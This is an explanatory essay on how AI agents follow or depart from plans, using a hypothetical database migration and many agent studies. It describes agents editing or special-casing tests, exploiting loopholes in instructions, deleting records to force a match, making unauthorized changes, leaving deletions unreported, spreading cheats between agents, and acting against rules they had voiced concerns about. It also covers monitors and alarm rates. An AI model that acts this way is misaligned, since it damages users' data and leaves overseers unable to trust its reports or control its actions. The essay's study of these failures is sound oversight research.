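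The same events could affect the database move. If the new server's disk fills up, the agent has to add a step to free up space. If the payments team closes the shop, the agent can cut step 3. If a colleague creates a separate database for gift cards on Tuesday, "every record" covers more than it did on Monday, so the agent has to copy that database too. If the hosting company schedules network repairs for the same night, the move needs another date.

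Veloso and colleagues also put monitors on rejected alternatives. If bad weather rules out landing in Washington, which would otherwise be the better plan, the planner keeps monitoring the weather there and reconsiders when it clears. Causal links can't detect when a rejected alternative becomes possible. Suppose the engineer rejected replication because the old server's software did not support it, and a colleague upgrades the software before the move. The upgrade breaks no causal link and makes no kernel false, but it removes the main reason for closing the shop.

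Most of the evidence that such monitors help comes from small problems built to test them. When a shortcut opened up during planning, the planner with monitors found it and finished sooner, though it saved less time if the shortcut appeared late. When a condition that no step could restore became false, the planner without monitors kept producing plans that could not work. Veloso and colleagues had not yet settled how a planner should decide whether to respond to a monitor. For example, if replication becomes possible an hour before the move, the engineer should probably ignore it.

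Monitoring a plan also takes time and effort. Boutilier (2000), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, calculates when a check is worthwhile. In the simplest case, its value is the probability that the condition has failed, multiplied by how much better it is to find out now than when the step fails. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance that the new server lacks room, and that discovering this halfway through the copying would needlessly keep the shop closed for three hours. Checking before step 3 takes a few seconds and saves nine minutes on average. Some checks are useless if made too early. For example, a driver gains little from hearing about a traffic jam that will probably clear before they arrive.

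### Harms that a step prevents

Some steps are meant to prevent harm, and a planner has no reason to include them unless someone makes avoiding that harm a condition. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a hypothetical software agent told to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that had no backup.

They propose two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent to ever make false a condition that was true at the start, and it overrides the agent's goal. A "restore" constraint lets the agent disturb something temporarily, such as decompressing a file, but requires it to put things back by the end unless the goal prevents this. With a "dont-disturb" constraint on files that have no backup, the disk-cleaning agent could copy a file to tape before deleting it or find another way to free space. If it could do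 neither, it would have to refuse the job.

The engineer might forbid the agent from destroying the only intact copy of any order. This rule would have stopped the agent from deleting the old server on the eighth day, when the server held the only copy of the missing orders, as long as the agent had checked for other copies first.

### A checklist

Putting these pieces together, someone who knows what a step is for can give its effect, what needs that effect, the assumptions behind the step, the alternatives that the planner rejected, and the harms that the step guards against. For two steps of the database plan, the answers might be:

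| What to know | Step 3: stop new writes | Step 7: keep the old server |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Nobody can change the data | The original data stays usable for seven days |
| What needs the effect, and for how long | Copying, comparing and switching, until the switch is complete | Recovery from faults that appear late, until the week is over |
| Assumptions | Every program that writes to the database obeys the stop; the company can afford to close the shop overnight | Faults will come to light within a week; the old disk will last that long |
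| Rejected alternatives | Replication with the shop open | Relying on the ten o'clock backup |
| Harms to guard against | Orders that vanish during the move | Permanent loss of records that the copying garbled |

An engineer who knew only the effect of step 7 could notice that the old server was gone, but would need the second row to judge whether that mattered. The assumptions indicate when a week is too short. The rejected alternative is useful when the agent proposes to delete the server because "we have the backup", since the backup lacks every order placed after ten.

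Research on explaining software agents has produced a similar list. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes a method that answers "why did you do X?" by citing the goals the agent was pursuing, its beliefs (including whether preconditions held), and its preferences among the options. The method has no separate category for harms, although a designer could express some of them as goals.

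### What the checklist misses

Filling in the checklist for every step is a lot of work, and some entries may be unavailable. Myers (2004), in *Toward a Theory of Qualitative Reasoning about Plans*, points out that causal links require a full list of preconditions and effects for every action, which people in many fields don't have. People also want to record relations between parts of a plan that causal links don't cover. Myers therefore proposes a looser, qualitative description of how parts of a plan affect one another.

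Missing effects are the more dangerous gap. Suppose the old server runs a nightly program that charges customers for their orders, and the agent copies this program along with the data. For the next week both servers run it, and customers pay twice. The double charging breaks no link in the table and makes no kernel false. Weld and Etzioni's constraints would miss it too, because their method requires each action's description to list everything the action changes. Better descriptions would help, but *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar) argues that any model of a complex setting is inevitably incomplete.

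Current agents do cause side effects of this sort. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, an agent uploaded a code repository as the task required but published a secret access key with it. Automatic checks often test only for the result the user requested. The checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) confirmed that a requested record existed but not that the agent had left everything else alone, so an agent that also created a duplicate would have passed. The researchers had to audit the agents' changes separately. Even with a complete checklist, an overseer still has to ask what else a step might change.

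When a language model fills in the checklist, the reasons it writes may have had little to do with why it chose the step, whereas the links in STRIPS come from the computation that produced the plan. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans and their explanations for using tools can be plausible justifications after the fact.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker in a simulator with a known correct action for every decision. The models nearly always did what they said they would do, with mismatches in 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Their decisions followed less reliably from their reasoning. In about a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could interpret, the model estimated the inputs correctly and restated its rule, then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule. If these results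 carry over to other work, an agent that says it will copy from the old server will very probably do so, but its stated reason deserves less confidence.

Stated reasons can also misrepresent how much each fact affected a decision. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changed one fact at a time in a scenario about whether to go ahead with a deployment. When a probability was raised, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Models also left facts that did change their decisions out of their explanations.

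Written reasoning can still steer an agent, even if it is an unreliable record of why the agent acted. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that when the reasoning an agent had written for one decision was inserted into another, the agent's action followed the inserted text.

An overseer can use an agent's stated reasons to judge whether a deviation does damage, or to predict what the agent will do when the plan no longer fits. The engineer can check whether a comparison needs the data to stay unchanged, whatever led the model to write that down. If the reason is correct, it is good enough for judging damage, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent will do. If the agent wrote "seven days" only because similar plans use that figure, its explanation about late faults may not stop it from shortening that period once it notices the rental fee.

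The engineer can partly test this before approving the plan. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests models' explanations by changing the circumstances and checking whether the behavior changes as the explanation would suggest. The engineer could likewise tell the agent that the rental fee has tripled, or that the shop will be closed all night anyway, and ask for the plan again. If the agent now proposes to delete the old server on the second day, the engineer has learned something that the agent's original explanation of step 7 left out.

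## How often do AI agents depart from the written plan, and does it matter?

AI agents often depart from written plans, even plans they wrote themselves. Users complain about it online, and 11.5% of the reports in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describe an agent leaving the expected course. In some tests, well over half of the runs departed from the plan at some point. Many of those runs still completed the task, so an overseer who investigates every departure will spend most of their time on harmless ones.

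### A score for compliance

The 21,120 runs that Hirzel and Jabbarvand analyzed came from SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software. Its standard plan has four phases. The agent navigates to the faulty code, reproduces the bug with a new test, patches the code, and validates the patch with tests. A script sorted each action into a phase, and the researchers then calculated three fractions for each run:

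- Coverage is the share of the planned phases that appear at least once.
- Order looks at when each planned phase first appears. It is the size of the largest group of phases that appear in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention.

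The compliance score is their geometric mean:

C = ∛(coverage × order × fidelity)

A perfect run scores 1. In one run where the patch failed, the agent reproduced the bug before reading the code, then patched and validated. Coverage and fidelity were both 1. Three of the four phases were in the right order, so order was 3/4 and the score was about 0.91.

The same formula works for the database move. Suppose the agent skips the test restore and copies the data before it stops writes. Six of the seven steps appear, and at most five of them are in the planned order, so the score is ∛(6/7 × 5/7 × 1), or about 0.85. In a second run, the agent carries out all seven steps in order but also checks disk space, measures the network speed, messages the support team, updates the server inventory and writes a report. Those five extra steps reduce fidelity to 7/12 and the score to about 0.84. The second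 run scores slightly lower even though it is harmless and the first could lose orders.

The scores are even more misleading for some of the earlier cases. The run that lost the orders scores a perfect 1, because loading the ten o'clock backup counts as copying, and matching two lists of tables counts as comparing. If step 7 counts as present once the waiting begins, deleting the old server on the second day adds one unplanned phase and scores 0.96. The sensible response to the failing disk adds three (copying to the spare machine, checking the copy and shutting down the old server) and scores 0.89.

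Hirzel and Jabbarvand designed the score to compare how models follow a plan, and it does that well. But it gives every step the same weight and doesn't account for what later steps depend on. To weight the steps differently, someone would need to know what each one protects.

### What happens when the plan changes

The four models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small kept to the planned order but did extra work, such as running the software's existing tests. GPT-5 mini did this too, and often skipped reproducing the bug when it was easy. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan, but it left phases out or did them in the wrong order, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least of the four.

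Successful runs by Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 had higher compliance scores than their failed runs. For the other two models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and one of them, GPT-5 mini, had higher scores on its failed runs. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on hard bugs, which it was less likely to fix. A simple correlation between compliance and success is therefore weak evidence about whether following the plan helps.

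The researchers got better evidence by changing the plan. Besides the standard plan, they tried seven other settings:

| Setting | Behavior | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Agents fell back on habits from training, often with fewer phases | Fell for all four models, most for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction phase, or no validation phase (two settings) | Some agents did the missing phase anyway | Overall, fell further than with no plan |
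| Extra tests of existing functions | DeepSeek-V3 had trouble fitting them in | Fell slightly for two models and more for the DeepSeek models |
| Summary of changes at the end | Little changed, except for DeepSeek-R1 | Little changed, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproducing | Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug first anyway | Fell moderately for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Reminder of the plan every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more, the others about as before | Rose for all four models |

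Part of the damage from poor plans came from formatting errors. When its plan left out the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote commands in a format the program couldn't read on 349 of the 497 bugs. But GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small also did worse, and they reproduced bugs less consistently under this plan than with no plan. They seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip that phase. So if an engineer leaves the comparison out of the database plan because it is obvious, the agent may skip it, even if it would have compared the databases unprompted.

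Each model also fixed 11 to 34 bugs only when it had no plan, or 4 to 16 after the researchers excluded bugs whose results varied between identical runs. In the cases they read, the agent had followed the standard plan, written a faulty reproduction test, and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. This was a failure to replan, because satisfying the test made sense only if the test captured the bug. Without a plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, although it may have seen the fix during training.

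Reminders helped even the models whose compliance didn't improve. Hirzel and Jabbarvand think the reminders kept agents from straying into irrelevant parts of the software as pages of output accumulated after the plan. On 31 harder bugs from a second benchmark, compliance fell by an average of 13%.

### Do agents follow their own plans?

SWE-agent's plan came from its designers, and an agent might take its own plan more seriously. To find out, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans for household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). Each plan then went into the prompt of an ordinary executor, which chose one action at a time. A run kept its plan's structure if every step that the checking program could match to an action happened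 in the declared order. Extra actions didn't count against it. The share of runs that passed was:

| | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45% across three benchmarks. Eight of the nine figures in the first three rows fall within that range, but Gemma kept its structure in only 12.1% of runs on SWE-bench, so the full range is 12 to 45%. The abstract leaves out WebArena, where agents did better. The paper's text gives 66 to 69% for WebArena, which also doesn't match the paper's table.

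Agents followed longer plans less reliably. On ALFWorld, they kept the structure of 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this drop is expected because one missed step fails the whole run. An agent with an 80% chance of keeping each step would keep about 37% of plans with four or five steps and 24% of those with six or seven. DeepSeek-V4's figures were 37% and 21%, but Gemma's fell from 50% to 5%, far more than this effect can explain. Long plans also tended to be hierarchical, with goals divided into subgoals, and agents rarely kept that structure.

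People often disagree about whether a run followed its plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71, and the checking program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. But in the study by Hirzel and Jabbarvand, people had almost no trouble assigning single actions to phases. So an overseer can usually tell what an agent did, but may find it harder to say whether the whole run followed the plan.

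These are fairly small or inexpensive models, but stronger ones depart from instructions too. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) took 358 programming tasks and added instructions about how to do the work, such as which files to leave alone and when to run tests. Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer, followed 70.1% of the individual instructions but followed every instruction on only 19.0% of tasks. Failures were most common on instructions about the order of work, the use of tools and reporting. Although the agents ignored some of the instructions, they finished about as many tasks as they did without them. Task completion changed by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across 14 combinations of model and agent program.

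### Does enforcing the plan help?

Oota and colleagues also built four executors that enforce a plan's structure. The predefined executor follows a fixed list. The sequential one revises the remaining steps after each result. The hierarchical one divides the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers, and the search executor tries several plans from a fresh start and has a judge choose the best run. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded at these rates:

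| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Plan in the prompt, not enforced | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Predefined | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Sequential | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Hierarchical | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Search | 91.8% | 40.0% |

The search executor raised the score on ALFWorld from 48.0% to 91.8%, but it made more than three attempts per task on average. The researchers therefore gave the agent without a plan three attempts and the same judge to choose among them. It reached 52.6%, and would have reached only 60.0% if the judge had always recognized a successful attempt, so retries explain only a small part of the gain. On SWE-bench, three attempts without a plan did slightly better than search. The hierarchical executor scored highest on SWE-bench without choosing among complete attempts, though it calls the model many more times than an ordinary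 executor does.

The predefined executor enforces the written plan most strictly, and it improved DeepSeek-V4's results the least. The sequential executor, which can rewrite later steps, did better on both benchmarks. One exception was Gemma, which succeeded most often on Mind2Web with a fixed list.

Finishing the plan was also not the same as finishing the task. DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical executor completed every planned step in only 37% of the household tasks but succeeded in 84% of them, so nearly half of its runs succeeded with planned steps left undone. The sequential executor completed all its steps every time, partly because it could revise them, but still failed more than a third of the tasks.

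### What if every departure raised an alarm?

An overseer could have a program raise an alarm whenever a run departs from the plan's wording. The alarm's usefulness depends on rates that nobody has measured well, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose that 1% of runs defeat the plan's purpose, that 90% of those involve a visible departure, and that 40% of the runs that don't defeat the purpose depart harmlessly.

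Out of 1,000 runs, 10 would then defeat the plan's purpose. Nine of these would raise an alarm, but the tenth would not, because it would follow every step. Of the other 990 runs, 396 would also raise an alarm. The overseer would receive 405 alarms, of which about one in 45 would be real. At five minutes each, checking them would take almost 34 hours.

If h is the share of runs that defeat the purpose, d the share of those that visibly depart, and f the share of other runs that depart, then the share of alarms that are real is:

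hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

With d kept at 90%, other assumptions give:

| Runs that defeat the purpose | Other runs that depart | Alarms per 1,000 runs | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 405 | 2.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 108 | 8.3% |
| 5% | 40% | 425 | 10.6% |
| 0.1% | 40% | about 400 | 0.2% |

The 40% is lower than most of the rates that Oota and colleagues found. The 1% is a guess, and the evidence is mixed. The 12.8% rate of unauthorized changes in successful office tasks suggests that minor harm is more common. Serious misconduct seems to be much rarer. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of coding runs, many of them from deliberate tests. But that monitor is meant to detect signs of misalignment, and might miss an honest mistake such as copying from an old backup.

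A check in real use shows some of the same problems, with far fewer alarms. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) describe seven of their own projects, in which Claude Opus 5 did nearly all the work. After each block of tasks, the agent compared the files that had changed with the files the tasks were supposed to change. It was meant to stop if any other files had changed.

The agent flagged 11 of 247 checks. File-syncing software caused six of these flags, and changes that the researchers requested or authorized caused three more. Another came from a test command that rebuilt some files. The last came from harmless temporary files left by a syntax check that the executor ran on its own initiative. In one project, after the syncing software triggered a stop, the researchers told the agent to resume without asking at each step.

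The check also missed a departure that mattered. While revising a book, the agent misread an ambiguous reply as permission to replace a chapter's figures and added tasks for this to the approved list, so the check didn't flag the replacement. When the researchers objected and had the agent restore the original figures, the check flagged the restoration. The agent ran and recorded these checks itself, and its logs contain other undeclared changes that it had marked as clean, so the count of 11 is probably too low.

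Better knowledge of purpose would make alarms more useful. Suppose the program in the first calculation could ignore departures that still leave every later step with what it needs. If this removed 95% of the false alarms and one real alarm, about 28 alarms would remain, eight of them real. An overseer could reasonably investigate all 28.

### When should an overseer insist on the letter?

The case for enforcing a plan is strongest in work where a correct result can hide a missing step. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four models written business procedures in two ways. Some runs had the whole procedure in the prompt. In others, a server released each step only after the agent had reported on the previous one. In a procedure for vetting business customers, 31 to 49% of the correct answers with the whole procedure in the prompt came from runs that had largely skipped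 the prescribed checks. When the server released one step at a time, this fell to 0 to 8%.

Sometimes carrying out a step is part of the plan's purpose. A bank that has to show it vetted a customer, for example, can't just guess correctly about them. Similarly, *CXBench* (2026) grades customer-service agents separately on result and process, because an agent can file a dispute correctly without giving the required disclosures.

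Written limits are useful even when no program enforces them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in paired tests, Claude Code never went beyond the request when the prompt stated what it was authorized to do, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the prompt omitted that statement.

But enforcing the procedure can reduce accuracy. Across 12 types of procedure, the three more capable models in Schabert and Peters' study lost between 2.5 and 4.7 percentage points of accuracy when they received one step at a time. The smallest model gave more correct answers that were backed by the procedure, though its overall accuracy hardly changed. The losses were largest in procedures that branched, because agents couldn't prepare for steps they couldn't see. On one video-classification procedure, accuracy fell by an average of 21.6 points across the models.

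Enforcement also makes an agent repeat the mistakes in a plan. In one warehouse procedure, the barcode tool was faulty, so following the instructions gave the wrong answer in 41% of cases. Agents given the whole procedure did better because they bypassed the tool. Schabert and Peters excluded this procedure from their results, but an overseer who didn't know about the fault would have seen only that the agents had skipped a required check.

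Steps 3 to 6 of the database move have to happen in order, so a program could refuse to switch traffic until the agent has stopped writes, copied the data and compared the databases. But it would also have to check what the comparison had established. If it only waited for a message that step 5 was complete, it would have let the agent switch traffic on the night the orders were lost.

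## How can an agent follow a plan and still defeat its purpose?

Requiring an agent to complete every step doesn't help if it does so in a way that defeats the plan's purpose. On the night the orders disappeared, no disk failed and nobody moved the deadline, so the agent had no reason to replan and didn't. It found quicker ways to satisfy steps 4 and 5 than the engineer had in mind.

### Four ways it happens

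An agent can meet a completion test in an easier way than the engineer expected. Suppose the engineer wrote that step 5 is complete when the two databases match. The agent compares every record and finds that 312 orders are missing from the new server. The copying program rejects the discount code they all use, which the shop introduced at eleven that evening. The agent deletes the 312 orders from the old server, runs the comparison again and gets a match. The engineer wanted a match as evidence that every record had arrived, but two databases also match if both lack the same orders. The agent then keeps the old server for seven days, as step 7 requires, but the orders someone would need to recover from it are gone.

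An agent can also read an instruction more literally than anyone meant it. Step 7 tells the agent to keep the old server. The agent keeps it but uses it to test a software upgrade that rewrites the order tables, so by the seventh day the original data is gone.

An agent can also defeat a plan's purpose by how it fills a gap in the wording. The agent could load the ten o'clock backup because step 4 doesn't specify where the data should come from. An agent has to fill dozens of gaps like this to carry out any plan, and most of its choices do no harm.

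Finally, permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. Suppose the engineer lets the agent wipe the old server once a checked copy exists on a spare machine, and a standing rule lets it clear a spare machine whenever the same data exists elsewhere. Before wiping anything, the agent checks both conditions and finds them true, because each machine holds a copy of the other's data. It then wipes both machines, though wiping only one would have left the company with an intact copy.

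One execution can involve more than one of these. The lost orders resulted from a gap in step 4 and an easy route through step 5.

### Does the agent know what the engineer meant?

An agent could do any of this by mistake, in which case a better explanation of the plan's purpose might prevent it. A better explanation will help less if the agent understood the purpose and chose the easier reading of the plan anyway.

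Psychologists have studied deliberate cases in people. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, 2021) describes exploiting a loophole as doing what someone says but not what they want. A child told to put a tablet down might lay it on the table and keep playing. Parents surveyed for the paper said their children often did such things, starting at around five or six. One attraction is that a loophole seems safer than refusing. *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which both adults and children thought using a loophole would get them into less trouble than open disobedience.

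A person who deliberately uses a loophole has to infer what the other party wants, see that it conflicts with their own goal, and spot an ambiguity that lets them pursue their own goal while appearing to comply. A language model that understands people better is therefore also better equipped to use loopholes.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether models exploit ambiguity in a user's request. In one experiment, they told a model to keep as many gold rings as it could but to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" rings. Llama-3.1-70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials of this kind. When they asked it separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it correctly answered "more than one" every time.

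In another experiment, models had to apply a card game's scoring rule, whose words "and" and "or" could be read two ways. The researchers reversed the payoffs in half the cases, so a model that always read the rule the same way would gain nothing on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most, though much less than the maximum. In one case it worked out that the natural reading gave it 10 points, looked for another reading, and argued for one that gave it 90.

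These models are old, and the researchers gave them a goal that conflicted with the user's. But an agent moving a database can easily have a competing goal, such as a standing instruction to keep costs down. The models that exploited the word "some" did so whether the objects were cheap or expensive, and whether they had ten or 10,000 of them. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent will read instructions this literally only when little is at stake.

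### Tests that contradict the specification

Proving that an agent took a shortcut is usually hard, because a good solution and a clever cheat can pass the same tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gets around this by taking programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers but include a test that requires it to reject 7. No correct program can pass, so a pass shows that the agent put the test ahead of the specification.

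Zhong and colleagues made some tasks impossible by changing one expected answer, and others by adding a second test that contradicted the first. On real software bugs, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems with a changed answer.

Some agents edited the tests, although their instructions forbade it. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that detected a particular test, or that counted how many times a test had called it and changed its output accordingly. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created a type of value that counts as equal to any string.

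Editing a test violates the explicit instructions. The other tricks obey the rule against editing tests, but the strictest prompt also told agents not to shape their code around the tests. The rates therefore include both cases where agents followed the instructions but defeated their purpose and cases where agents disobeyed them. They measure how readily an agent puts passing a test ahead of what the test is for.

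In the newest results, the rate of cheating varies widely between models. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested five models on coding tasks made impossible by a contradictory test, with 120 attempts per model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol never edited the test file, but it cheated in 103 of its 120 attempts by writing solutions to fit the bad test.

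GPT-5.6 Sol had also faced 200 written dilemmas and had never chosen the shortcut. Asking an agent in advance whether it would cut a corner may therefore reveal little about what it will do. An overseer cannot rely on the agent to admit the shortcut afterwards either, because the three models that cheated explained the conflict clearly to the user in only 72 of 264 cases.

### How often do current agents cheat?

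Impossible tasks are artificial, so they may not show how agents behave in ordinary work. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it interferes with the scoring, meets a goal by means that defeat the goal's point, or oversteps a limit on what it may do. One agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

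The highest rates, which Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports, belong to Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

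The order near the top is uncertain because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on the impossible coding tasks but cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. On a Center for AI Safety benchmark that plants opportunities to cheat, its rate was 11%, the lowest of any model, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The benchmark's paper, *CheatBench* (2026), reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and acted on fewer of those they found. An older agent may have stuck to the plan partly because it never noticed the easier route.

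An engineer can use these figures to choose a model, but they don't give the probability that an agent will cheat on step 5. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that Gray Swan nonetheless regards cheating on low-stakes tasks as a sign of larger problems when more is at stake. Some models gave away one ring as readily as one paper clip, which is weak evidence for the same view.

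### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can pick up shortcuts from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna, worked on problems from ImpossibleBench. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

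When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of each member's submissions. A program marked a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated, even though the record was still empty.

Vaid traced the increase in cheating to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record and no such sentence. An engineer who writes "step 5 is complete when the databases match" also tells the agent what counts as success. Vaid tested only programming problems, but the result is a reason to write down what a match is supposed to show.

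Seeing a cheat succeed had a stronger effect. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated, probably because agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat.

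Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The results are less clear on whether agents keep cheating. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

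Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied the cheat when it was unlabeled, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't show which company's models best resist cheating.

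Suppose a second agent moves the company's stock database next week and reads the first agent's log. If the log shows that the first agent deleted unmatched records and then passed step 5, the second agent has a method and a sign that the method is acceptable. An engineer who discovers the deletion should correct the log as well as the database. Vaid has not yet tested whether removing a cheat from the log works better than marking it as rejected.

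### Is the author of the plan to blame?

One could blame whoever wrote the plan, since the agent followed it, and there is good evidence that wording matters. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on short problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt, which told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The rate fell to 1% under the strictest, which told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test.

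Stricter prompt wording can also help a model solve more tasks honestly. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 15 of 23 hacking exercises under an ordinary prompt and solved only 8 honestly. A prompt meant to discourage cheating cut the attempts to 2 and raised the honest solutions to 20. Another prompt eliminated the attempts, but the model solved only 14 exercises.

However, agents given the same wording can behave very differently. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the same impossible tasks, one never cheated and the other cheated 86% of the time. Whoever wrote a contradictory test made a mistake, but an agent can respond by reporting it.

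Ordinary instructions also rely on the listener to supply what is obvious. In one story that Choi and colleagues borrowed from Bridgers' research, someone asks a worker to fill the printer with "some paper". If the worker adds a single sheet, few people would blame the person who asked for not giving a number.

Tighter wording also works less well on more complicated tasks. On real software bugs with contradictory tests, the strict prompt cut GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%. *ProgramBench* (2026) gave models internet access and told them not to cheat, but AI judges still flagged 20 to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the source code of the program they were supposed to rebuild. In British government tests described in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden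 actions and then took them. Better wording can't fix that, because the agent already understood the rule.

Even with an agent that obeys every word, the engineer would have trouble closing every gap in step 5:

| Wording of step 5 | What still satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Compare the two databases | Comparing the lists of tables |
| Compare every record | Deleting unmatched orders from the old server and comparing again |
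| Compare every record and leave the old server unchanged | Comparing only the order numbers, so that garbled addresses pass |
| Compare every field of every record and leave the old server unchanged | Treating any field the program can't read as blank on both sides |

Each version of a plan closes a loophole that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes the same problem in training, calling it remarkably hard to design rewards that don't accidentally encourage unwanted behavior. It also notes that people exploit loopholes in their own institutions.

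The engineer would do better to write the purpose into the step: "Confirm that the new server holds, unaltered, every record that was on the old server when writes stopped." This rules out everything in the right-hand column, including routes the engineer hadn't thought of. But the agent still has to decide how much checking is enough to confirm this, and the instruction doesn't stop the copied program from charging customers twice. It also won't restrain an agent that, like Llama with the rings, knows what the user wants but has another goal.

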